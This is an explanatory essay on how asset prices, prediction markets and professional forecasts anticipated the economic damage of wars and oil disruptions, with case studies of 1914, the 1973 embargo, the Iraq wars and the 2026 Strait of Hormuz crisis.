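# How well markets and forecasters anticipate the economic impact of wars, sanctions and oil disruptions

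## How a forecast of economic damage is read from prices and scored

Wars, sanctions and blocked shipping routes can damage economies far from the fighting. Investors price that damage when they trade, and banks, governments and international bodies publish estimates of it. In 2026 war in the Middle East nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. The International Energy Agency, in *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*, called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the global oil market. Yet in October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected world growth to slow only from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1%, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). Six months earlier, the IMF had published a scenario in which growth fell to about 2%.

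### Trigger, severity and impact

A warning that a war in the Gulf will severely damage the world economy combines three claims, and any of them can be wrong even if the others are right. The first is that a trigger will occur, such as an invasion, an embargo or the closure of a strait. The second is about severity, which is how large the disruption will be and how long it will last if the trigger occurs. The third is about impact, which is the change in prices, output or asset values that a disruption of that severity would cause, compared with what would have happened without it.

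A change in a growth forecast can differ from the estimated impact of a war because it also reflects other causes. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, cut its forecast of growth in 2026 by 0.2 percentage points, to 3.1%. But IMF staff estimated that they would have forecast 3.4% in peacetime, which puts the war's impact at 0.3 points. Later growth figures also mix causes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, raised its 2026 figure to 3.2% in December, partly because of a boom in artificial intelligence investment, as Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports.

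Calm prices are hard to interpret for a related reason. Suppose share prices dip 1% while two countries mobilise and, for simplicity, that a short war would cost investors nothing. Three different sets of beliefs would produce the same dip.

| What investors believe | Chance of war | Chance that a war is long | Loss in a long war | Dip today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War is unlikely | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
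| War would be short | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| War would do little harm | 50% | 50% | 4% | 1% |

If a long war then comes and share values fall 20%, only investors in the third row misjudged the damage. Those in the first row gave the war a low chance and those in the second gave a long war a low chance, but both groups estimated the damage correctly. An observer cannot tell from the 1% dip which row applied without other evidence, which economists have several ways of getting.

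### Event studies

An event study measures the effect of a piece of news on an asset by comparing the asset's return around the event with the return one would otherwise have expected. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual procedure. The researcher first fixes the event date and an event window around it, often the day of the news and the day after, since some news arrives when the exchange has closed. The researcher then takes an earlier stretch of trading, for instance the 120 days before the window, and estimates how the share normally moves with the market:

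*R* = α + β × *R*ₘ + noise

Here *R* is the share's return on a given day, *R*ₘ is the return on a broad market index, β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its average drift. The abnormal return is whatever this relation leaves unexplained during the event window:

*AR* = *R* − (α + β × *R*ₘ)

For example, an airline with a β of 1.2 and an α close to zero would normally return 1.2 × −2% = −2.4% on a day when the market falls 2%. If war breaks out that day and the airline falls 6% instead, its abnormal return is −3.6%. If the market rises 1% the next day and the airline falls another 0.5%, the second abnormal return is −0.5% − 1.2% = −1.7%, and the cumulative abnormal return is −5.3%. If the airline's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 1.5%, the standard deviation over two days is 1.5% × √2, or about 2.1%. The cumulative abnormal return is therefore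 about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, which is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Short windows work best because longer ones include more unrelated news. MacKinlay calculated that a study of 50 firms would detect a true 1% effect 94% of the time with daily returns, 35% with weekly returns and 12% with monthly returns.

Wars fit this design rather badly. In the airline example, the war probably caused the market's 2% fall too, but the method subtracts it. The −5.3% is how much worse the airline did than its usual relation to the market implied, so it is useful for studying airlines but misleading for studying the economy. To study the whole market, a researcher has to use a cruder benchmark, such as the index's own average daily return, and accept noisier estimates. A war also hits every firm on the same day, whereas the standard tests assume that firms' event windows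 do not overlap. When 500 firms share one date, their returns move together and provide far fewer than 500 independent observations. A share index also reflects the expected profits of listed companies, which can differ considerably from national output.

### When investors saw it coming

News is seldom a complete surprise. In MacKinlay's example of 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies, firms with good news had an abnormal return of 0.97% on the day of the announcement, after gaining 1.00% over the preceding 20 trading days. A study of the announcement day alone would have missed about half the effect.

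Armies usually mass in plain view, so the problem is likely to be worse for wars. Suppose investors give a probability *p* to a war that would cut share values by a fraction *L*. Prices will have fallen by about *p* × *L* before the outbreak, so they fall by only about (1 − *p*) × *L* when it happens.

If war would reduce share values by *L* = 15% and investors put its probability at *p* = 0.7, an index that would stand at 100 in peace and 85 in war trades at 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 85 = 89.5 before the outcome is known. When war breaks out, the index drops 4.5 points to 85, a fall of about 5% from the previous day. A newspaper would report a mild reaction, although the war reduced share values by 15% compared with peace.

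Prices can even rise on the first day of a harmful war. Suppose the 15% loss is the average of two equally likely cases, a short war that lowers the index by 5% and a long one that lowers it by 25%. The index is still at 89.5 before the war. If the first hours of fighting convince investors that the war will be short, the index rises to 95, a gain of 6%, because the good news about severity outweighs the bad news that war has started.

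To estimate the full effect, the researcher divides the fall by 1 − *p*, so the estimate is very sensitive to the guess at *p*. A 4.5-point fall implies a full effect of 9% if *p* was 0.5, 15% if it was 0.7 and 45% if it was 0.9. *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) proposes replacing the guess with a price from a prediction market. Contracts in these markets pay a fixed sum, say one dollar, if a stated event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests a probability of about 70%.

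Their test case was the night of the 2004 American presidential election. In the afternoon, leaked exit polls cut George W. Bush's chance of re-election by about 30 points on the prediction market, and futures on the S&P 500 share index fell about 0.7%. Dividing the fall in the index by the fall in Bush's chance implies that the index would be 2.3% higher under Bush than under John Kerry. In the evening, his chance rose 65 points and the index rose 1.3%, which implies a difference of 2.0%. The estimate for the whole night was 2.1%. The three economists then imitated a conventional study, using nine reasonable event windows and assumed probabilities of 30%, 50% or 90%. The 27 resulting estimates ranged from −7.5% to 12.8%, and only one matched the 2.1% estimate.

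Errors in *p* also do not cancel out over many events. For the elections from 1928 to 1996, assuming that each side had a 50% chance gives an estimated market gain of 1.3% on a Republican victory, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using the odds from the betting markets of the time gives a significant gain of 3.0%. A wrong *p* thus tends to bias the estimated effect toward zero, so even a large sample of conflicts can make market reactions look smaller than they were.

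The method has a weakness when applied to war, which, unlike an election result, does not have a fixed meaning. A troop movement that raises the odds of war may also change how long investors expect it to last. The ratio of the two price changes then combines the effect of war becoming more likely with the effect of a change in its expected severity.

### From contract prices to probabilities

A contract price of 70 cents does not necessarily mean a 70% chance. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, raised the main objection, using a model in which traders disagree about the odds, care only about expected profit and stake equal sums. Everyone who puts the chance above 70% buys the contract for 70 cents, and everyone who puts it lower takes the other side for 30 cents. A dollar buys more contracts at 30 cents than at 70, so the two sides match only when 70%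 of the traders are buyers. The price therefore shows only that 70% of traders think the chance is above 70%. Their average belief could be as low as 49%, if the buyers sit just above 70% and the sellers at zero, or as high as 91%, if the buyers are certain and the sellers sit just below 70%.

In reply, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, described conditions under which the price equals the average belief, and found that the two are usually close in a broad class of models. How close depends on traders' risk aversion and the spread of their beliefs. Prices reach Manski's bounds only when traders' beliefs are distributed in unusual ways, so a price in the middle of the range is a fair rough guide to the average belief. Prices near zero or one are less reliable. Interest alone distorts them. For example, a contract certain to pay a dollar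 in a year sells for about 96 cents when safe investments earn 4%.

Contract prices can also give a conditional forecast, such as the chance that oil will cost more than $150 if the strait closes. If a contract on the closure costs 20 cents, and a contract that pays only if the strait closes and oil also passes $150 costs 6 cents, traders put the chance of $150 oil given a closure at 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. In 2003 the American defence research agency DARPA planned an exchange that would have sold combinations of contracts on geopolitical and economic events (Wolfers and Zitzewitz 2004, *Prediction Markets*), but it never opened.

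### Reading a futures curve

The most closely watched evidence of how long an oil disruption will last is the futures curve, which shows today's prices for delivery at successive later dates. If oil for December delivery costs much more than oil now, traders can buy oil now, store it and sell it forward, which narrows the gap. But they can't use December's oil to meet demand in March, so a shortage can push near-term prices far above later ones. Traders call this backwardation, and the date at which the curve levels off gives a rough idea of when they expect the shortage to end.

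Crude started 2026 at $61 a barrel and was above $100 by 18 March. That day, MUFG's *Brent Forward Curve Believes Hormuz Closure is Relatively Transitory* (2026) interpreted the much lower prices of Brent contracts for delivery in late 2026 as a sign of a sharp but fairly short disruption. Later deliveries were still cheaper two months on, when oil averaged about $103 in May and contracts for delivery in six to twelve months traded between $80 and $95, according to CaixaBank Research's *The new (im)balances in the oil market*.

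Futures prices for later delivery may be lower because investors expect the strait to reopen, or because they expect consumers to use less oil and other producers to pump more, so the futures curve mixes the disruption's expected severity with its expected impact. A futures price is also an average over possible outcomes and may not match any of them. For example, a contract at $85 is consistent with an 80% chance of $70 and a 20% chance of $145.

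The remaining difficulty is the risk premium, the compensation that one side of the contract earns for bearing the other's risk. An oil producer who wants a guaranteed price may accept $85 for oil that everyone expects to fetch $90. In a war scare the premium can run the other way, as refiners and airlines pay extra for certainty. Christiane Baumeister and Lutz Kilian warn in *A General Approach to Recovering Market Expectations from Futures Prices* (2014) that premia change over time and often make the futures price a poor measure of what the market expects. Correcting the price also gives a different result for each estimate of the premium. Baumeister and Kilian choose the estimate whose corrected prices have forecast most accurately, because the true expectation must, by construction, have the smallest average squared error of any predictor. This method needs a long run of data, and a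 premium that fits ordinary years may fit the weeks after a closure poorly.

### Scoring a probability

Two common checks on a forecaster's stated probabilities are calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

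Suppose two of ten crises become wars. A forecaster who gives every crisis a 70% chance of war has a Brier score of 0.41, the average of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 for each of the two wars and 0.7² = 0.49 for each of the other eight crises. A second forecaster, who knows only that a fifth of crises become wars, says 20% every time and scores 0.16. A third scores 0.10 by giving a 50% chance to four crises, including the two that become wars, and 0% to the other six. The second and third forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but the third has a better (lower) score because those forecasts also separate the riskier crises from the rest.

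On its own, a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a 5% forecast was accurate. If a forecaster makes twenty independent forecasts of 5% and all are accurate, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the events occurs, but less than a 2% chance that four or more do. But if a rival had said 40%, the event was eight times as likely under the rival's forecast, and an observer who had favored the first forecaster at nine to one should now be close to undecided. With wars, this evidence accumulates slowly because wars are rare and because one war settles dozens of related questions at once, so those questions amount to far fewer than dozens of independent tests.

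### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states what its author expects, while a scenario works out what would follow from assumptions that the author may think unlikely. Scenarios often come without a probability, and without one they can't be scored as predictions. The fair test is to check whether the assumptions came true and, if they did, to compare the projected damage with the actual damage. If they did not, the scenario has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Scenarios are therefore a safe way for an institution to issue a warning, since it can claim credit if the worst happens and point to the assumptions if it does not.

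In April 2026 the IMF replaced its usual baseline with a "reference forecast" of 3.1% growth. This forecast assumed that the disruption would fade by the middle of the year, in line with commodity futures prices on 10 March, so it was largely not a separate estimate of how long the disruption would last. The IMF also published an adverse scenario with growth of 2.5% and a severe one with growth of about 2%. In the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026), staff explained that the severe scenario assumed energy disruptions lasting into 2027. The IMF wrote that both scenarios became more likely as the fighting went on, but its summary gave no probability for either.

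In early July the strait had still not reopened, and the IMF now assumed it would reopen later that month (Fortune, 2026). The reference forecast had been wrong about severity, but its growth figure of 3.1% matched the Fund's October estimate exactly. Calling the 3.1% a success or the 2% a failure ignores the conditions attached to each forecast, and the conditions for the 3.1% were not met.

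## 1914 and 1973: two shocks whose damage was underestimated

The First World War and the Arab oil embargo of 1973 both did more economic damage than most investors and forecasters expected. In July 1914 investors failed to see that war was imminent, although writers had described the financial effects of a great European war for decades. In 1974, after the embargo had ended, economists still expected the American economy to recover within months.

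### Bond yields in July 1914

Before 1914, investors in London could buy the bonds of every European great power. Bonds pay fixed interest, so their prices fall when buyers demand higher yields, as they tend to when they fear that war will bring inflation or default. *Earning from History?* (Ferguson 2008) followed these yields week by week. A Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914, and Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July.

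| Government bond yield | 26 June | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |

A day after the ultimatum, British and Russian yields were the same as before the assassination, and only Austria's had risen by more than a tenth of a percentage point. *Political risk and the international bond market* (Ferguson 2006), an earlier study of the same market, gives larger moves. According to passages quoted in Safehaven's *Deceived By a Mirage*, yields rose between 22 and 30 July by 0.26 percentage points in Britain, 0.22 in France, 0.17 in Germany and nearly half a point in Austria and Russia. The French and Russian figures don't match the table, but neither set of figures shows a rise of more than half a point before the markets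 closed.

The British consol was a bond that paid interest forever, so its price was the annual payment divided by the yield. A rise in the yield from 3.33% to 3.55% therefore meant a fall in price of about 6%. *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson 2005) recounts that in 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch estimated that a great war would immediately cut the prices of securities by 25% to 50%. If investors accepted Bloch's range, a 6% fall implies that on the day Russia began general mobilisation they put the chance of such a war between one in eight and one in four. Some of the selling came from people who needed cash, which would make the implied chance lower.

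### How the exchanges closed

Vienna's stock exchange closed on 27 July, and by 30 July every exchange on the Continent had shut. Continental investors who needed money sold their holdings in London. Foreign borrowers could not or would not repay trade debts that London's merchant banks had guaranteed. Other banks called in their loans to dealers on the stock exchange, the dealers sold shares to repay them, and the falling prices bankrupted several firms. The Bank of England raised its discount rate from 3% to 8% in two days to keep gold in the country. London and New York both closed on 31 July, four days before Britain entered the war. London did not reopen until January 1915, and New York did not resume unrestricted trading until April.

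The record of share prices therefore stops before the war was certain, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen in the war's first week. Ferguson thinks the collapse would probably have been as extreme as in 1929, if not worse. The exchange rate kept moving, and between 23 July and 4 August the pound rose from $4.88 to $6.25 as Europeans sold American assets and brought the money home.

Governments then limited the immediate damage. Britain postponed most debt payments, issued emergency banknotes and promised to cover the Bank of England's losses on the unpaid trade debts. By the end of 1914, traders who met in the street while the exchange was closed had marked British government bonds down by only 9%, French bonds by 13% and Austrian bonds by 23%. The larger losses came later. By 1920, investors who had kept British government bonds had lost 46% after inflation, and those who had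 kept British shares had lost 27%. Russia's Bolshevik government defaulted in 1918, and by 1923 hyperinflation had made German bonds worthless, although later laws restored part of their value.

### Why investors missed the war

One explanation is that the bond market had become less responsive to politics. Ferguson found that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880, and he thinks the main reason is that national bond markets had become more separate. In *The Paradox of Diminishing Risk (Perception) in a Dangerous World* (2005), he adds that new savings banks, which often had to buy their own country's bonds by law, pushed yields down and made the world look safer than it was. Yields held down in this way are a poor measure of war risk. But Ferguson concedes that this cannot explain why London was so slow to react in July 1914.

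A second explanation is that investors had seen recent crises pass. The historian Richard Roberts, in *The unknown financial crisis of 1914*, points out that diplomats had defused a crisis in each of the three previous summers. Lord Rothschild, the leading banker of the day, said that the Balkan trouble would blow over, according to Standpoint's *Insider War Trading* (2014). Investors who agreed had reasonable grounds and were unlucky. Ferguson argues that the war was not a high-probability event and looks inevitable only in hindsight. The economist Hélène Rey, in a published comment on Ferguson's paper, objected that a handful of great wars cannot show whether markets are complacent, because nobody had counted how often prices signalled wars that never came. A list of famous disasters also leaves out the crises in which calm investors were right.

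The third explanation is that investors expected a short war. This fits the modest losses of late 1914, and Ferguson writes that the illusion was more common among financiers than among soldiers. But it doesn't explain the calm of early July. Once a great war looked likely, investors sold so heavily that the exchanges had to close, so they clearly expected even a short one to do serious damage. The timing suggests that they first underestimated the chance of war and then, after it started, its length.

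Norman Angell's bestseller *The Great Illusion* (1910) argued that conquest could no longer pay, even for the winner, because modern wealth depended on credit and trade that a conqueror would destroy. Angell did not predict that governments would therefore keep the peace, and he thought war remained a danger as long as people believed it paid. The book nevertheless has a reputation for declaring war impossible, and Ferguson's 2008 paper describes it as arguing that war between the great powers had become an economic impossibility.

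Angell was partly wrong about who would suffer. He wrote that if a foreign battleship sailed up the Thames, investors would dump the aggressor's bonds and its economy, not Britain's, would suffer. In the last week of July, British yields rose more than German ones because London was where frightened investors could still sell. German bondholders lost far more in the end, but the British lost heavily too.

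After 1918 investors watched for war more closely. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and by October 1938 *The Economist* thought that nearly everyone in the City had seen a strong possibility of war. But foreseeing the war did not help investors choose what to buy. American shares had far outperformed British ones in the First World War, so money moved from London to New York in the 1930s, but British shares did better in the Second World War.

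### What forecasters expected for 1974

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States. They lifted the embargo on 18 March 1974, but by then the OPEC cartel had quadrupled the price. American output fell by 2.1% in 1974, the largest annual fall since the 1940s, according to Arthur Okun's *A Postmortem of the 1974 Recession* (1975). The S&P 500 lost almost half its value between January 1973 and October 1974. Oil cannot account for the whole loss, because shares had already been falling for nine months when the embargo began.

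Every quarter the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) surveyed about fifty professional forecasters. Okun tabulated their median forecasts for 1974.

| Date of survey | Output, 1974 on 1973 | Output, end of 1974 on end of 1973 | Prices, 1974 on 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1973 | +2.6% | +2.8% | +4.6% |
| December 1973 | +1.1% | +1.0% | +5.9% |
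| February 1974 | +0.6% | +0.8% | +7.0% |
| May 1974 | −0.3% | −0.2% | +8.4% |
| August 1974 | −1.2% | −1.7% | +9.4% |
| Actual | −2.1% | −4.9% | +10.3% |

The August 1973 forecast did not predict the embargo. Okun considers such predictions a job for experts on foreign policy and commodities. The forecasts made during the embargo are more revealing. In January 1974 forecasters did not expect imported oil to cost more than $8 a barrel, but it eventually passed $12. Most assumed that the embargo would end near the middle of the year and that car sales would then recover. The embargo ended earlier than that, yet output kept falling.

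The government made similar errors. In February 1974 the president's Council of Economic Advisers put the cost of higher oil prices at less than 1% of national output and called this "probably an outside estimate". The Council also predicted that output in current dollars would rise by $102 billion, which was exactly right, but only because two errors cancelled out. The typical forecast at the time was for 7% inflation and about 1% growth, but prices rose 10.3% and real output fell 2.1%. Time's *Forecasts Edging Up to Recession* (1974) reported that a senior official later conceded that output would probably fall in 1974, after the administration had forecast growth of 2% to 4% in the second half.

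The survey also asked for probabilities, so its forecasts can be scored. In May, the forecasters gave average chances of 51%, 30% and 21% that output would fall in the second, third and fourth quarters (NBER 1974). It fell in all three, which gives them a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. All three falls were part of one recession, so this is close to a single test. But the forecasters had plenty of information by then. They knew that the embargo was over and that output had dropped in the first quarter, and about half of them consulted an outside econometric model.

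In the August survey, forecasters still expected a slow recovery to begin in the fourth quarter, with growth of 0.4%, according to NBER's (1974) summary. Output instead fell by about 2.3% that quarter. Even the next survey, which NBER called much more pessimistic, predicted a drop of only 1.1%. Forecasters often miss recessions unrelated to oil, too. *Has Macro Forecasting Failed?* examines ten forecasts for the downturn years of 1954, 1958, 1970 and 1974, eight of which predicted growth.

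### Oil or monetary policy

How badly forecasters misjudged the 1973 oil shock depends on how much of the following recession it caused. In 1983 the American economist James Hamilton made the best-known case for oil as a cause of recessions. He found that a sharp rise in the price of crude had preceded all but one of the American recessions since the Second World War, typically by about nine months. Earlier changes in output, unemployment and the money supply did little to predict these price rises. If some other weakness in the economy had caused both the price rises and the recessions, it should have shown up in those figures first.

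Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian argue the opposite in *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?* (2002). They say that monetary expansion and contraction can produce high inflation and falling output without any cut in oil supply, and that monetary policy also helps to explain the rise in the oil price itself. Their main evidence is that the prices of other industrial commodities surged before the oil price did. In *A Monetary Explanation of the Great Stagflation of the 1970s* (2000), they also argue that more expensive imported oil raises consumer prices but may lower the GDP deflator, which measures the prices of domestic output. Yet a nearly identical measure rose by 10.3% in 1974. Price controls complicate the record further. President Nixon had imposed them in 1971, and when the last of them lapsed in April 1974, companies made the price increases that the controls had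 delayed.

Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Mark Watson took a position between the two. They argued that the oil shocks came from outside the economy, but that much of the damage came from the Federal Reserve's response. Kilian's *Oil Price Shocks, Monetary Policy and Stagflation* presents this view as the main rival to his own.

Okun's figures give some support to each side. When output falls by 2%, household income after tax normally holds steady, but in 1974 it fell by 2.7%. He attributes about half of this fall to relative prices, above all the price of imported oil, and most of the rest to taxes. Inflation had pushed households into higher tax brackets, so federal income tax took a larger share of their earnings during a recession. He blames interest rates for the collapse in housebuilding, which had started to decline before the embargo. Even the Shadow Open Market Committee, whose economists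 usually stressed the money supply, concluded in 1975 that the economic decline up to September 1974 was mainly a response to "real shocks".

The steepest fall came after that, in the last three months of 1974, when oil had been expensive for most of a year. Output dropped by almost as much in that quarter as it had in the previous three combined, when it fell 2.7%. Okun explains that businesses had mistaken the weak sales of early 1974 for a temporary effect of the embargo, so they kept adding to their stocks and retaining workers they didn't need, and then cut both abruptly. He thinks that without the oil shock there might well have been a slowdown but no recession. If Barsky and Kilian are right, forecasters made a smaller mistake about oil and a larger one about monetary policy.

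### Why the damage exceeded the forecasts

In both cases the first disruption set off others that forecasters had left out. Austria's war with Serbia drew in the other great powers within a week. The fighting lasted four years, and governments paid for it with debt and inflation. The 1973 oil embargo lasted five months, but oil prices stayed high after it ended.

The emergency measures of August 1914 probably prevented a financial collapse, and the losses mounted later. In 1974, by contrast, tax and interest rate policy made the recession worse, and few forecasters had allowed for that.

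Borrowers in 1914 and oil buyers in 1973 also had few substitutes. London financed much of the world's trade in 1914, and when it stopped lending, the crisis spread well beyond Europe. In 1973, drivers and factories could not replace their cars and boilers within a few months. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in the quantity bought for each 1% rise in price. If it is 0.1 over a few months, the price has to rise by roughly 50% to cut demand by 5%. Expensive oil also reduced incomes more than it would in 2026, because economies then used far more oil for each dollar of output. A few economists warned early in 1974 that expensive oil would act as a tax on consumers whether or not the embargo ended, but many forecasters ignored them.

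## The wars over Iraq, 1990-91 and 2003: markets that put a price on war

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition expelled its army early in 1991. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. Economists have measured investors' fears about these two wars unusually directly, because traders could buy options on oil during the first and bet on the fall of Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, before the second. Both times, fear of an economic disaster had a large effect on market prices, but the disaster did not follow.

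### Oil after the invasion of Kuwait

The invasion and the United Nations embargo took about 4 mb/d of Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil off the market. WTI, the American benchmark, rose from about $21 a barrel on the eve of the invasion to about $40 in October. Buyers had more protection than in 1973. Oil & Gas Journal's *Price Hikes, Fears of Oil Supply Crisis Trail Iraq Attack on Kuwait* pointed to emergency stocks and idle wells elsewhere in OPEC, which would ordinarily make up for a major cut in supply. The article suggested that prices could collapse as quickly as they had risen if the conflict did not spread.

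Other forecasters were gloomier. Oil & Gas Journal's *Analysts' Crisis Scenarios Gauge Oil Price Directions* reported a near consensus among them that the crisis had no quick and cheap solution, so oil would stay expensive. A minority expected a short crisis. Merrill Lynch noted that Iraq's oil-producing neighbours were now its enemies, unlike in earlier Middle East crises.

On 16 January 1991 WTI closed at $32. The bombing of Iraq began that night, and the next day oil closed at about $21, a fall of a third. Saudi Arabia and other producers had by then replaced most of the lost barrels, so fear that Iraq would wreck Saudi oilfields probably accounted for much of the remaining premium. If traders expected oil to settle at $20 with the fields intact and at $60 with them lost, a price of $32 implied a 30% chance of losing them, and a price of $21 implied less than 3%. The American government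 also announced that it would sell oil from its emergency reserve, which may explain part of the fall.

Oil fell by a third that day because the news suggested that the war would be less severe than markets had feared. Shares can rise on the first day of a harmful war for the same reason. An event study of that day would wrongly suggest that war makes oil a third cheaper. The invasion of Kuwait had cut supply five months earlier.

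The later damage to Kuwait's oil industry had little effect on prices. *Biggest Oil Spill Tackled in Gulf Amid War, Soft Market* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reported that the market was still softening in early February while millions of barrels of crude poured into the Gulf from a Kuwaiti terminal. Two weeks later, *OGJ Newsletter* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reported a consensus that oil prices would fall further. The bank County NatWest forecast that Brent would average $19 to $20 over the year whether the war was short or long, and the actual average was about $20.

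### How option prices reveal a distribution

A futures price gives only an average of the outcomes that traders expect, while options contain more information. A call option on oil is the right to buy a barrel at a fixed price, called the strike, by a set date. A call with a strike of $50 ends up worthless if oil never passes $50. The prices of calls with neighbouring strikes therefore show what traders would pay to receive a dollar only if oil ends up in a particular range.

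Suppose calls with strikes of $30, $40 and $50 cost $6, $4 and $2, and calls with strikes of $60 and $70 cost nothing. A trader buys one call at $50 and one at $70, and sells two at $60. This costs $2 and pays $10 if oil ends at exactly $60, less if it ends a few dollars away, and nothing if it ends below $50 or above $70. If we ignore interest and risk premia, the cost implies that traders see a 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, chance of a price around $60. The same trade centred on $40 costs 6 − (2 × 4) + 2 = $0, so traders see almost no chance of a price around $40 and expect oil either to stay cheap or to jump. A graph of these chances would have two humps, and the futures price could easily fall in the gap between them.

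William Melick and Charles Thomas, economists at the Federal Reserve, applied this idea to oil options traded in New York between July 1990 and March 1991. They described the work in *Using Options Prices to Infer PDF's for Asset Prices* (1996) and a 1997 version, *Recovering an Asset's Implied PDF from Option Prices*. Market commentary at the time focused on three outcomes: a return to pre-crisis conditions, perhaps after a peaceful Iraqi withdrawal; a severe loss of Gulf oil, perhaps through damage to Saudi facilities; and a prolonged stalemate. Melick and Thomas therefore described the future oil price as a mixture of three bell-like curves (lognormal distributions), each with its own centre, spread and weight. For each trading day, they chose the mixture that best fit the option prices.

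The owner of one of these options could exercise it before it expired, so its price did not depend only on the price of oil on that date. Melick and Thomas dealt with this by calculating the highest and lowest price each option could have under a given mixture. The two limits were close together, so they left little uncertainty.

The resulting distributions matched the commentary and implied a significant chance of a major disruption. An analyst using the usual Black-Scholes method, which assumes a single lognormal curve, would generally have overestimated that chance and underestimated how much such a disruption would raise the price. A single curve can account for expensive high-strike options only by widening, which makes moderately high prices look too likely and very high prices too unlikely.

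The method has two limits for judging warnings of disaster. For oil prices above the highest strike, option prices give only the total probability and the average price, so they cannot show whether traders feared $60 oil or a small chance of $100 oil. Option prices also include a risk premium, as futures prices do, so the implied chance of a shortage may be higher than traders believe it to be. Melick and Thomas cite studies that found little sign of such a premium in oil futures, although those studies could not rule one out during a crisis.

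The scenarios published in 1990 and the prices of oil options reflected much the same possible outcomes, but the option prices also implied how likely those outcomes were. A major loss of supply had a substantial implied probability, though it was not the expected outcome. The loss did not occur, so the worst warnings were never tested.

### A contract on Saddam Hussein

In autumn 2002, as the American government threatened to invade Iraq, published estimates of the cost varied widely. In *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003) tried to estimate the expected damage from market prices before the war began. They used contracts on Tradesports, an Irish betting exchange, that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a stated date, such as the end of June 2003. Between September 2002 and early February 2003, the probability implied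 by the June contract ranged from 37% to 80%.

The market was tiny, with about $11,000 of trading a month in the June contract, so the three economists compared its prices with the odds of an invasion regularly published by William Saletan, a journalist at the online magazine *Slate* who did not know about the betting. The two series had a correlation of 0.88. The contract measured the chance of war only approximately, since Saddam Hussein could have gone into exile without a war or survived one for months, but most experts thought both unlikely.

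Leigh and colleagues then estimated how shares moved with the contract:

Δln(*S&P 500*) = *a* + *b* × Δ*p* + noise

Here Δ*p* is the change in the implied probability of war, Δln is roughly the percentage change in the share index, and *b* is the effect of moving from no chance of war to certainty. For oil they used the change in the dollar price, and added the yield on the bonds of Venezuela's state oil company, because a crisis there was cutting supply at the same time. They assumed that the same political news moved the contract and the other markets, not that the contract moved the others, and they measured the relative size of the responses.

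The answer depended on how they matched the data.

| Method | Effect of 10 more points of war probability on oil | On the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily changes | +$0.54 | −0.4% |
| Daily changes, allowing the contract to react two days late | +$1.00 | −1.1% |
| Changes over 5 trading days | +$1.12 | −1.5% |
| Changes over 10 trading days | +$1.05 | −2.0% |
| Changes over 20 trading days | +$1.31 | −1.9% |
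| Levels instead of changes | +$0.92 | −2.6% |
| Daily changes, using Saletan's odds to correct for errors | +$1.20 | −4.4% |

The daily figures are probably too low, because the contract traded rarely and sometimes reacted to news after the share market had, so their changes on a given day often did not match. The estimate from levels is probably too high, and using levels can also make unrelated trends look connected. The economists chose the five-day figures, in which each 10-point rise in the contract went with a rise of about $1 in the oil price and a 1.5% fall in shares.

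### From 10 points to a whole war

The best-known result, that war would cut American share prices by about 15%, is the five-day estimate multiplied by ten. It assumes that each percentage point in the chance of war has the same effect outside the 37% to 80% range that the contract covered as within it. On the same assumption, when oil cost $35 and the chance of war was 75%, the price would have been $27.50 without a war and $37.50 with one.

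Wolfers put the lost wealth at $1.1 trillion and said that shares had absorbed about 95% of the war's effect by mid-March, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Study Finds Heavy Cost of War*. The $1.1 trillion is the difference in wealth between war and peace, so it cannot be found by comparing share prices on two dates. The newspaper wrongly described it as a loss since September 2002. The contract already stood at 80% in late September, so most of the discount must have been in share prices by then.

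Markets expected a comparatively modest effect on oil. News that raised the price for immediate delivery by $11 a barrel raised the price for delivery in June 2003 by $5 and at the end of 2003 by about $2, and had no effect on prices for delivery in 2004. This pattern was close to the intermediate scenario of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which assumed a fairly quick war and at least six months without Iraqi oil. The center's scenarios for the average price in 2003 ranged from $26 after an easy victory to $60 if Iraq's oilfields burned and the conflict spread.

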